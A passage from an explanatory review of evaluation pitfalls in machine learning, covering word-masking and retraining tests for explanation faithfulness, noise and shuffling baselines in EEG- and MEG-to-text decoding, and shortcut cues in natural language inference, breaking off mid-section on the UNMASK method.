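If deleting a word or covering it with a placeholder changes the prediction, the edit may have removed information the classifier was using, or the classifier may be responding to an input unlike its training data. Blanking part of a heartbeat recording raises the same problem. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected to tests that blank parts of images because a researcher who sees only the drop in performance cannot tell which of the two caused it.

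### How two causes give the same drop

Three hypothetical classifiers each add up a weight for every word in a review and convert the total $z$ into a probability of "positive", $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For the review "a gorgeous, witty movie", each classifier's total is 3, so the probability is 0.95. The word "movie" has a weight of zero. A researcher then replaces one word with a placeholder that never occurred in training, so the training data did not determine the placeholder's weight.

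| Classifier | Weight of "gorgeous" | Weight of placeholder | Probability with "gorgeous" covered | Probability with "movie" covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| B | 0 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Masking "gorgeous" has the same effect on classifiers A and B, although only A relies on the word. C relies on it as much as A does, but its output does not change because the effect of the placeholder happens to offset the effect of removing the word. An unfamiliar placeholder can therefore hide a classifier's reliance on a word, or make a classifier appear to rely on a word when it does not.

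Covering "movie" is a matched control that separates A from B. It also exposes C, but only through a difference of 0.04, because a probability of 0.95 has little room to rise. This correction is harder to make for real networks because they do not simply add up words. The effect of a placeholder can depend on the words around it and on the number of other placeholders.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but disagree with how Hooker and colleagues describe it. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the word clearly caused the drop. Asking what the model would have predicted if masked text had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training.

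Their own objection is that the output on unfamiliar text depends on things nobody meant to measure. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then tests it by masking the word. Every masked input is the same lone placeholder, which never occurred in that training. The model's output for the placeholder depends largely on its random starting values and training settings, yet every importance score is calculated by comparison with that output. People expect such a score to reflect what the model learned from the data.

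### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five methods of removal.

| Method | Treatment of a removed token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The token keeps its place, but the rest of the text cannot draw on it |
| Mask token | A special placeholder takes its place |
| Slicing out | The text closes up around the gap and becomes shorter |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent the token inside the model |
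| Marginalizing | Another language model fills the gap in several plausible ways, and the researcher combines the classifier's outputs |

They used BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained more thoroughly. The tasks were SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2, where it judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. For each model and task, they trained ten classifiers from different random starting points, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random.

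Hase and colleagues used accuracy as an indirect measure of how unfamiliar the altered inputs were to the model. Low accuracy is weak evidence by itself, since a sentence missing 80% of its words is hard to classify even if the model is used to inputs altered that way. But the choice of which tokens to remove did not depend on the method, so they attribute differences in accuracy between methods to how unfamiliar each method's inputs were.

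The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the margins were up to 2.4 and 4.7 points, respectively. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and marginalizing was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The poor result for marginalizing is surprising, because it is the only method that gives the classifier whole sentences. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues removed tokens from each text in ten different random ways and took a majority vote. Marginalizing was too slow for that, so they used one removal per text. With 80% of tokens removed, a given token survives at least one of ten removals with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, so the vote drew on far more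 of the text. Another likely reason is that a generator filling in four-fifths of a sentence produces a largely new one, whose correct label may differ.

The mask token has an advantage with these two models because they learned to fill in masked words during their original training. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that such training usually masks only 12% or 15% of tokens, while a masking test may mask as much as the whole text. They add that a model probably forgets the mask token during later training on a particular task.

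### Adding masked texts to the training data

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is counterfactual training. For each text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random, so damaged texts were no longer unfamiliar at test time. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the removal methods. The largest remaining difference they report is 2.2 points, between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80% of tokens removed.

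The training also changed the results of word-importance tests. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most lowered BERT's confidence in its prediction. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, removing those words lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary classifiers and by 31.6 in counterfactually trained ones. The researchers also searched for a few words that would keep confidence high on their own. On SNLI, the ordinary classifiers were 1.5 points more confident with only those words than with the full text, while the counterfactually trained ones were 15.4 points less confident.

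Both results fit the idea that ordinary models give extreme outputs on fragments, which makes it easy to find words that look decisive. But the 24-point gap on BoolQ can't confidently be attributed to unfamiliar inputs alone. Counterfactual training teaches a model to classify from whatever words remain, so it may also have spread the model's reliance over more words, making any single group matter less.

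Madsen, Reddy and Chandar extended the method. They mask half the texts in each training batch, drawing a new masking rate between 0% and 100% for each one, and leave the other half intact. They then use a statistical test for unfamiliar inputs to compare the model's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on masked validation texts. They acknowledge that failing to detect unfamiliarity doesn't prove the inputs are familiar, but the earlier methods had no such check.

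### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues had earlier proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). A researcher removes the supposedly important parts from both the training and the test data, then trains a new model on what is left. Because the new model has been trained on inputs with those parts missing, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

They demonstrated the need for this with ResNet-50, an image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged pictures still contained enough information for most of the original accuracy. About 13 of the 76 points were lost because even the new network needed the removed information,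 and the other 63 because the first network could not handle such pictures.

Hase and colleagues, among others, reply that the retrained model is no longer the model under test. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed parts were very likely informative to the original model too. That inference is weakest when the original model may have relied on a shortcut. For example, if it relied on an actor's name and ignored the reviewer's opinion, removing the opinion would still lower the accuracy of a new model that had learned to use the opinion.

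If accuracy does not fall after masking and retraining, the original classifier may or may not have relied on the masked words. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the original classifier used only "great". With that word masked, a new classifier can learn to use "liked" and do just as well, so "great" would appear not to have mattered. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculate the importance of the remaining words after each round of masking and retraining, so that "liked" is masked next. This makes the comparison of importance methods fairer, but the later rounds show what the retrained classifiers rely on rather than what the original did.

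Retraining can also leak the correct label. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, explain that the pattern of removed parts may carry information about the class. If an importance method tended to mask the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, a new classifier could infer the label from the position of the mask. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on random masks, which are unrelated to the importance scores. At test time, they never remove more of the input than they masked during fine-tuning. However, the copy is still a different model from the original.

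### Why masking scores cannot rank models

Some researchers have used masking tests to compare whole models, on the theory that a model is easier to interpret if masking its most important words quickly changes its prediction. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, showed why this fails. They masked each text's tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. With $m_k$ for the share of text $k$ that they had masked at that point, or 1 if the prediction never changed, the score over $K$ texts is

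$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k$$

The table gives the results for BERT and RoBERTa, with all figures out of 100.

| Task | F1, BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Prediction never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0 / 35.5 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0 / 86.0 |
| Toxic news comments (Civil Comments) | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 |
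| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5 / 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models classify almost equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are not toxic, and BERT's prediction changed at some point for 91% of them. If the tested comments had the usual mix and BERT classified most of them correctly, it must have switched from "not toxic" to "toxic" on roughly four comments in five. Most of those changes were errors, because hiding words does not make a harmless comment toxic, yet they raise BERT's fidelity score. RoBERTa usually kept its prediction, which Crothers and colleagues describe as arguably a strength.

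Masking words can make a classifier's outputs erratic, as one film review shows. The classifier gave the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 71.7%. Masking "The" and "and" as well left only "words" visible, and the probability rose to 94.8%. The extra masking added no evidence of a positive opinion, so the rise must come from how the classifier handles a row of placeholders.

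Crothers and colleagues also found that masking moved the models' internal representations of texts away from those of the original data, and that masking more tokens moved them further. They conclude that researchers can use masking scores to compare different explanations of one model, but not to rank models by interpretability.

### Fluent replacements from a generator

Another approach is to avoid damaged text by filling the gap left by a deleted word with plausible wording. Balkır and colleagues did this, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) did something similar for autoregressive models in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. These models, which include most current chatbots, learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, so their training does not normally involve filling gaps.

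Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three language models as editors. An editor receives a target label and a text with some words masked, and fills the gaps to fit the label. The classifier was Gemma-2b, a small Google model, which they used both fine-tuned for the task and off the shelf. They masked the most important 10% of tokens, let the editor fill them in, and masked another 10% at a time until the classifier's prediction flipped or they reached 50%.

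They measured how strange each text was by calculating its probability under the classifier's own language model. A text counted as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences, so about 1% of ordinary sentences would also count. The table shows the share of edited SST-2 sentences that were out of distribution by this measure. The ranges cover three ways of choosing the important words and, in the first row, all three editors.

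| Replacement | Off-the-shelf Gemma | Fine-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's wording | 1.3–10.9% | 0.4–2.0% |
| Deletion | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Attention mask | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |

For the off-the-shelf model, the editors removed most of the inputs' unfamiliarity. The attention mask and mask token, which Hase and colleagues had recommended for BERT and RoBERTa, did badly here, so advice about one kind of model may not apply to another.

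The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them to mean that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to damaged text, but they also note that it weakens the general knowledge of language needed to detect such damage. The measure may therefore have stopped working on the fine-tuned model, in which case damaged text could still be affecting its predictions.

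Fluent replacement also changes what the test measures, because the editor writes new words that support another label instead of only removing words. A good classifier should change its prediction when such an edit succeeds, so the useful result is how much the editor had to rewrite. For the fine-tuned model on SST-2, the best method of choosing words needed 32% to 35% of tokens masked on average, compared with 44% to 46% for words chosen at random. Since the random edits were just as fluent, this difference is evidence that the words chosen by the best method mattered more to the classifier.

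### Measurements on recent language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much an explanation's rating depends on the way tokens are removed. They used seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. As a control, they did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that it beat at preserving the original prediction.

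In their example, the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" has a 0.78 probability of being positive, against 0.50 for an empty input. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, so the two words preserve $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50)$, or 79%, of the signal. Filling the gaps instead gives "gorgeous a seductive an", with a probability of 0.61, so the same words preserve only 39%.

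The choice of method sometimes reversed the conclusion. For one Llama model on explanations of SNLI judgements, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than chance. On long film reviews, the same model scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Changing the method moved the result across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence in only 5 of 28 comparisons.

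The random sets are a control, like the random blanking of equal duration in the heartbeat study. The reversals show that this control isn't always enough, because the damage can depend on which words remain and what fills the gaps.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured strangeness through its effect on the mix of predictions. Let $p(y)$ be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to label $y$, and $q(y)$ the share after masking. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical:

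$$D = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

If a model splits its predictions evenly between two labels on intact texts but 78% to 22% on masked ones, $D$ is about 0.17. Llama-3.1-8B still had roughly this value on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after retraining on masked text, so retraining does not always remove the skew.

Sridhar and colleagues' own correction adjusts the model's output without changing the model. It multiplies the raw label scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, using values that make predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals as closely as possible. They report that this often reduced the skew more than retraining did. But a skew can also arise because masking changes the correct label, rather than because the input is unfamiliar. If a researcher masks the insults in toxic comments, "not toxic" becomes the correct label for more of them,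 yet this measure would count the additional "not toxic" predictions as bias.

Another recent method masks words at random, with important words more or less likely to be kept depending on the test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an attribution method can look better under this test just because its scores are higher. The scores are used directly as the probabilities of keeping each word, so a method whose scores average 0.8 keeps twice as many words as one whose scores average 0.4. They correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. The masked text is still unfamiliar to the model.

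Practice remains divided. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats a masking test as valid only if the model's training included masked contexts. *DMDIntel* (2026) ranks explanation methods by replacing the most important tokens with whitespace and measuring the drop in accuracy and confidence.

### What the remedies cost

Counterfactual training doubles the number of texts in each batch. It also lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points across Hase and colleagues' six data sets, with the largest loss, 1.5 points, on a set of questions about medical trials. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, and they must do so before the model goes into service. Applying it to a model already in use produces a new model, so the objection to retraining applies here too.

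Retraining after removal takes far more computation, because every importance method and every level of removal needs new models. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. Fine-tuning a single copy on random masks, as Zheng and colleagues do, takes much less computation, but Basu and Chakraborty object that the result describes how the model would behave if it could handle damaged inputs, while an auditor needs to know how the deployed model behaves as it is.

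Fluent replacement does not change the classifier, but it requires a second language model and is slow on long texts. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, marginalizing took more than ten times as long as the other removal methods. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the new wording can also introduce new evidence, including shortcuts that the editor has found in the classifier.

Correcting the output takes little computation, but it needs the model's raw scores, which companies that sell access to language models often withhold. Testing with two removal methods and random controls needs no training, and Basu and Chakraborty say each test takes minutes. However, if the two methods disagree, the test has not settled whether the words mattered.

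## Replacing brain recordings with noise

The edits described so far blank or cover part of an input. A more drastic edit replaces the entire input with random numbers. If a classifier scores as well on random numbers as on real data, its score does not depend on the content of the input. This test exposed a serious problem in research on turning brain recordings into text.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (Shukla, Torres and colleagues, 2025) describes headsets with 12 to 256 electrodes, which register changes within milliseconds but locate them only roughly. In a typical EEG-to-text experiment, people read sentences while wearing a headset, and a model has to reproduce each sentence from the recording. The long-term aim is to help people who have lost the ability to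 speak.

The usual model has an encoder, which converts the recording into a form that a language model can use, and a pretrained language model that writes the sentence one token at a time. Each step is a classification with the whole vocabulary as its set of labels. In the simplest version, the model picks the most probable token $v$ given the recording $E$ and the tokens it has already written:

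$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_v\; p(v \mid \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1}, E)$$

The correct label is the next token of the sentence that the person read.

### Teacher forcing

Under teacher forcing, the researcher replaces the model's own earlier tokens $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1}$ with the correct ones, $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$. This is a standard training technique because it speeds up learning, but in an evaluation it reveals much of the answer. After "the United States House of", a language model will predict "Representatives" whatever the recording contains. An early mistake also can't spoil the rest of the sentence, because the researcher corrects it before the next step. A person using such a system could not supply the correct words, since the system is supposed to find them.

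*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the correct sentence describes a film as neither particularly good nor monstrous. With teacher forcing, the model given EEG produced "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one." The text is garbled because the model predicted each word from the correct preceding words instead of its own output, but it matches the original in several places. A model trained and tested on random numbers produced exactly the same text. Without teacher forcing, the model given EEG wrote that someone "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946".

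### EEG and noise in four combinations

Jo and colleagues used ZuCo, two collections of EEG recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. An eye tracker recorded when each reader looked at each word, so the researchers could summarise the EEG for that word as 840 numbers describing the signal's strength in eight frequency bands. No test sentence appeared in the training data.

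They tested a 2022 model by Wang and Ji, built around the language model BART, and two variants that replace BART with Pegasus or T5. They trained each model on either EEG or random numbers, then tested it on either. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence. The columns show the training input followed by the test input.

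| Language model | EEG, EEG | EEG, noise | Noise, EEG | Noise, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 13.69 | 13.87 | 14.05 | 14.22 |
| Pegasus | 8.47 | 8.58 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| T5 | 16.64 | 15.42 | 15.95 | 15.54 |
| BART, teacher forcing | 39.31 | 39.34 | 39.67 | 39.69 |
| Pegasus, teacher forcing | 38.18 | 38.30 | 39.10 | 39.17 |
| T5, teacher forcing | 43.50 | 43.53 | 43.47 | 43.63 |

Teacher forcing multiplied the scores by between 2.6 and 4.5, while replacing the EEG with noise hardly changed them. The first two columns compare the same trained model tested on EEG and on noise. BART did slightly better on noise, so its score did not come from the recordings. In the last column, the model was also trained on noise, and BART's score was again slightly higher than with EEG throughout. The scores must have come from the language models' pretraining on English and from the training sentences.

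The one possible exception is T5 without teacher forcing, which lost 1.2 points when the test input changed from EEG to noise, and 1.1 points in a second experiment with a different mix of ZuCo recordings. T5 may have used the EEG signal a little, or the unfamiliar input may have lowered its score. Jo and colleagues do not report error margins, so the differences could also be due to chance.

Equal scores do not show that EEG contains no information about language, only that these models' scores did not depend on it.

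Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers report their evaluation methods openly and routinely include a noise baseline. Their 2025 journal version makes the same criticisms of teacher forcing and missing baselines, according to *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (Collautti, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The finding has held up with more models. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested eight models on ZuCo and found no statistically distinguishable difference between EEG and noise, with or without teacher forcing.

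### When the output collapses on noise

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, gave noise to three trained models without teacher forcing: Wang and Ji's model, GLIM (a 2025 model designed to work without teacher forcing) and their own model, SemKey. Content recall is the percentage of nouns, verbs and adjectives in the correct sentence that also appear in the output. The Fréchet distance measures how far the generated sentences as a group are from the real ones, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

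| Model | Content recall, EEG / noise | Fréchet distance, EEG / noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ji's model | 2.04% / 2.04% | 1.65 / 1.65 |
| GLIM | 1.24% / 0.56% | 0.57 / 0.72 |
| SemKey | 2.71% / 0.04% | 0.26 / 1.27 |

In this test, Wang and Ji's model wrote the same sentence for every input, so its scores could not change. GLIM lost more than half its content recall on noise but still wrote fluent sentences, many of them starting with "He was". SemKey produced gibberish, in one case a long run of "W."

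Wang and colleagues take this collapse as proof that SemKey bases its text on neural signals, but it shows only that the output depends on the input. A model that had learned only to distinguish EEG from other inputs, and wrote a random plausible sentence whenever it received EEG, would also collapse on noise without decoding anything. Random numbers are easy to distinguish from EEG, in which nearby moments and electrodes tend to have similar values. As with masked words, the output may reflect how unusual the input is. The gibberish also suggests this, because the best guess from an uninformative input would be a typical sentence.

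SemKey's results on real recordings are better evidence. Wang and colleagues checked whether each output was closer in meaning to the correct sentence than to three others chosen at random, and it was in 50.5% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The output must therefore have had some connection to the particular recording, although much of that connection could come from the topic alone. ZuCo sentences are either film reviews or Wikipedia text, and SemKey identifies which with 83.5% accuracy.

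Suppose the two topics are equally common and a model's output reflects nothing but the predicted topic. If the topic is right, the correct sentence competes only with the other sentences on that topic, and wins 46.9% of the time on average. If the topic is wrong, it wins only when all three alternatives share its topic and it then comes out ahead by luck, which happens 3.1% of the time. The expected score is

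$$0.835 \times 0.469 + 0.165 \times 0.031 \approx 0.40$$

Topic alone could therefore account for more than half of SemKey's advantage over guessing. With 24 candidates instead of four, topic alone would give a score of about 7%, but SemKey scored 16.2%, so its output must also reflect something else. That may include sentence length, because Wang and colleagues pad every recording to ten seconds, and the amount of padding shows how long the person took to read. Replacing the entire input with noise removes this cue along with the brain activity.

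### How the choice of noise can hide a shortcut

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found a shortcut that replacing the recordings with ordinary noise would not have revealed. They studied a decoder for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. The decoder had to identify the words in recorded speech from the MEG signal of a person listening to it. It received a three-second window of signal from the start of each word and processed all the windows in a sentence together.

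Words usually begin much less than three seconds apart, so neighbouring windows overlap. A network can match the shared samples to infer how far apart two words began, and so roughly how long the first one lasted. This helps to identify the word, since a short word like "the" usually takes much less time to say than a long one.

To test this, Jayalath and Parker Jones trained and tested the decoder on artificial signals unrelated to the speech. The scores are balanced accuracies, which here means the average accuracy across the 50 most common words. Guessing would give 2%.

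| Input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| MEG, windows processed together | 22.3% |
| One continuous artificial signal, cut into overlapping windows | 22.0% |
| A separate artificial signal for each window | 5.8% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| MEG, each window processed alone | 9.5% |

If the researchers had used only separate artificial signals, the fall from 22.3% to 5.8% would have looked like evidence of brain decoding. The continuous signal preserved the overlap and showed that timing alone could produce almost the entire score. The recordings did contain some information about the words, since the network that saw each window alone reached 9.5%, but the 22.3% score did not measure how much.

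Replacing recordings with noise that preserves a suspected shortcut can also rule out that shortcut. Jayalath and Parker Jones repeated the test on Brain2Qwerty, which decodes typed characters from MEG. Test accuracy was 34.9% with real recordings and 6.8% with artificial signals, so timing explains little of the model's performance.

An earlier system from the same laboratory did much better on real recordings than on noise. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones (2025) tested their trained decoder on noise with the same mean and standard deviation as MEG. Its BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.19 with real recordings and 0.07 with noise. Jayalath and Parker Jones now list this system among those that extended the approach that has the timing shortcut.

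The 2025 results also show why noise has to pass through every stage of a system. When a language model filled in words outside the decoder's vocabulary, the score on noise rose from 0.10 to 0.15, while the score on real recordings reached 0.25. The paper's headline improvement of 0.18 is over choosing words at random, and the improvement over noise processed in the same way is 0.10.

The noise baseline also has to come from the same data set as the EEG result. Zhang and colleagues built a new data set in which two people silently recalled Chinese sentences, and report that all eight models scored higher on its EEG than on noise. The score was the correlation between the model's representation of a recording and that of the sentence. The best model scored 0.171 with EEG and 0.065 with noise. But every model's noise score is identical to its noise score for ZuCo, a data set of English sentences.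 This suggests that the researchers used one noise result for both data sets. If so, the comparison does not show how well a model could do on the new sentences without a signal.

### Shuffling real recordings

Another control pairs real recordings with the wrong sentences. Every input then has the statistics of a brain recording, so the model cannot fail just because the input looks artificial. *Brain-to-text* (2015), a study of recordings from the surface of the brain, used a version of this control that shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place. *BrainLLM* (2023) used a control model that receives brain responses to other text.

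Jayalath and Parker Jones tested a new decoder with noise and shuffling. The decoder processes each word's window separately, which removes the timing shortcut. A language model combined the decoder's predictions into short requests that a patient might make. For the shuffled control, the researchers reassigned predictions made from real recordings to the wrong words. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the number of words in the correct sentence.

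| Information given to the language model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Predictions from noise | 97.1% |
| Shuffled predictions from real recordings | 88.3% |
| None | 73.8% |
| Correctly paired predictions | 36.6% |

Replacing the recordings with noise pushed the language model towards wrong words, making the error rate 23 points higher than with no brain input. The recordings therefore appear to reduce errors by 60.5 points when compared with noise, but by 37.2 points when compared with the language model alone. Shuffled recordings were also misleading, though less so. The correctly paired predictions beat all three baselines by a wide margin, which is strong evidence that the recordings contained information about the particular words.

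Collautti and colleagues used a control that falls between noise and shuffling. Their system converts a ZuCo recording into a point in a space of sentence meanings, finds the three nearest training sentences and has a language model merge them into one. For the control, they scrambled each recording in time and then assigned it to a random test sentence. Scrambling kept the recording's range of voltages but destroyed the order of events, so the inputs no longer resembled normal EEG.

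The output's similarity in meaning to the correct sentence averaged 0.181 with real recordings and 0.139 with scrambled ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The difference was statistically significant for four of the nine readers, and for one reader the scrambled recordings scored slightly higher. The real recordings helped a little on average, but scrambling may have lowered the comparison score by making the input unfamiliar.

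### Cues to the person, session and task

Shuffling intact recordings would avoid that problem, but it separates a sentence from everything in its recording, including cues that have nothing to do with language. In the MEG study, for example, a swapped-in recording would have its own word timings, so a decoder that relied entirely on timing would do worse, just as one that decoded brain activity would.

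Other cues come from the person and the recording session. Electrodes shift between sessions, and readers get tired. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of recordings correlated.

| Pair of recordings | Same sentence | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, close in time | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| Same person, different days | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| Different people | 14.3% | 14.8% |

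Changing the day or the person lowered the correlation by about 3 to 4 points, while changing the sentence changed it by about half a point or less. Across people, recordings of the same sentence were slightly less alike than recordings of different sentences. A model can therefore recognise the person or session much more easily than the sentence.

A model can exploit this when sessions or tasks differ in their text. In ZuCo, film reviews and Wikipedia sentences belong to separate reading tasks. Collautti and colleagues combined a task of each kind, so a model that recognised the task could retrieve sentences on the right topic without decoding what the person was reading. Their successful examples match the original mainly in broad subject, such as films or a person's birthplace. Shuffling recordings across both tasks would break the link between task and topic and lower the score. If recordings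 were shuffled only within the same person, session and task, that link would remain, so any advantage the correct pairing still had would have to come from something else.

Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) used a similar restriction in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*. One person read stories and articles over 52 sessions while a decoder tried to identify each word from half a second of EEG. The main score compared words only with others from the same recording run, so recognising the session could not improve it. The best decoder that processed each window alone ranked the correct word in its top ten 11.8 percentage points more often than a shuffled baseline did. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers selected each decoder using the same data they used to report its score.

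They also found that predictions contained information about the surrounding passage, but this could have come from the session. To check, they swapped predictions between nearby passages, some from the same session and some from different ones. If the predictions had reflected only the session, those from other sessions would have been useless. They report that most of the information depended on the text rather than the session.

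Even a shuffle within one session cannot separate a word's meaning from its appearance. Long and short words look different on a screen, and the brain's visual response to them may differ too. Marquardt and colleagues reduced this problem by randomizing each word's typography, but the number of letters still varied.

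## Replacing words that carry a suspected shortcut

Replacing an entire recording with noise tests whether a model uses its input at all. To test whether a text classifier relies on one particular cue, a researcher can remove the cue with an edit that keeps the correct label the same. Natural language inference suits this test because researchers already know some of its shortcuts. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral").

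### How researchers found the shortcuts

To build SNLI and MNLI, two large data sets for natural language inference, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' habits often made the label predictable from the hypothesis alone. Negating a sentence is a quick way to contradict it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

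Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing the cue "nobody is" is labeled "contradiction".

Word overlap is another shortcut. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but a classifier could get this right with the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words it all contains. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. They built a test set, HANS, in which the rule fails half the time. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge". Four models that did well on MNLI nearly always predicted "entailment" on HANS. On the examples where the rule fails, their accuracy was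 mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The problem has persisted. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), models trained on MNLI still predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS examples.

### A cue in the data may not matter to the model

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis has to rely on cues like these, but one that sees both sentences may not. Gururangan and colleagues thought that models given both sentences did rely on them. The best model they tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong, though the latter may also be harder for other reasons.

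In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore the premise when the hypothesis contains a strong cue. They edited premises so that a different label became correct, and found that the full model, which sees both premise and hypothesis, could still use the premise to overrule the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and data sets and found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and data. An association between a cue and a label is therefore a reason to test a model, but it does not show whether the model uses the cue.

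### How UNMASK tests a cue

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated both the search for cues and the test of whether a model uses them. Its main experiment used BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on MNLI three times from different random starting points.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, first reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of Python code that is true or false for any input. The negation rule, for example, is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 listed words, such as "no", "never" or "can't". GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the researchers' software removed duplicates and repaired or discarded faulty code.

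Statistical tests then select the rules associated with a label. For a rule $b$ and a label $y$, the strength of the association is the odds ratio:

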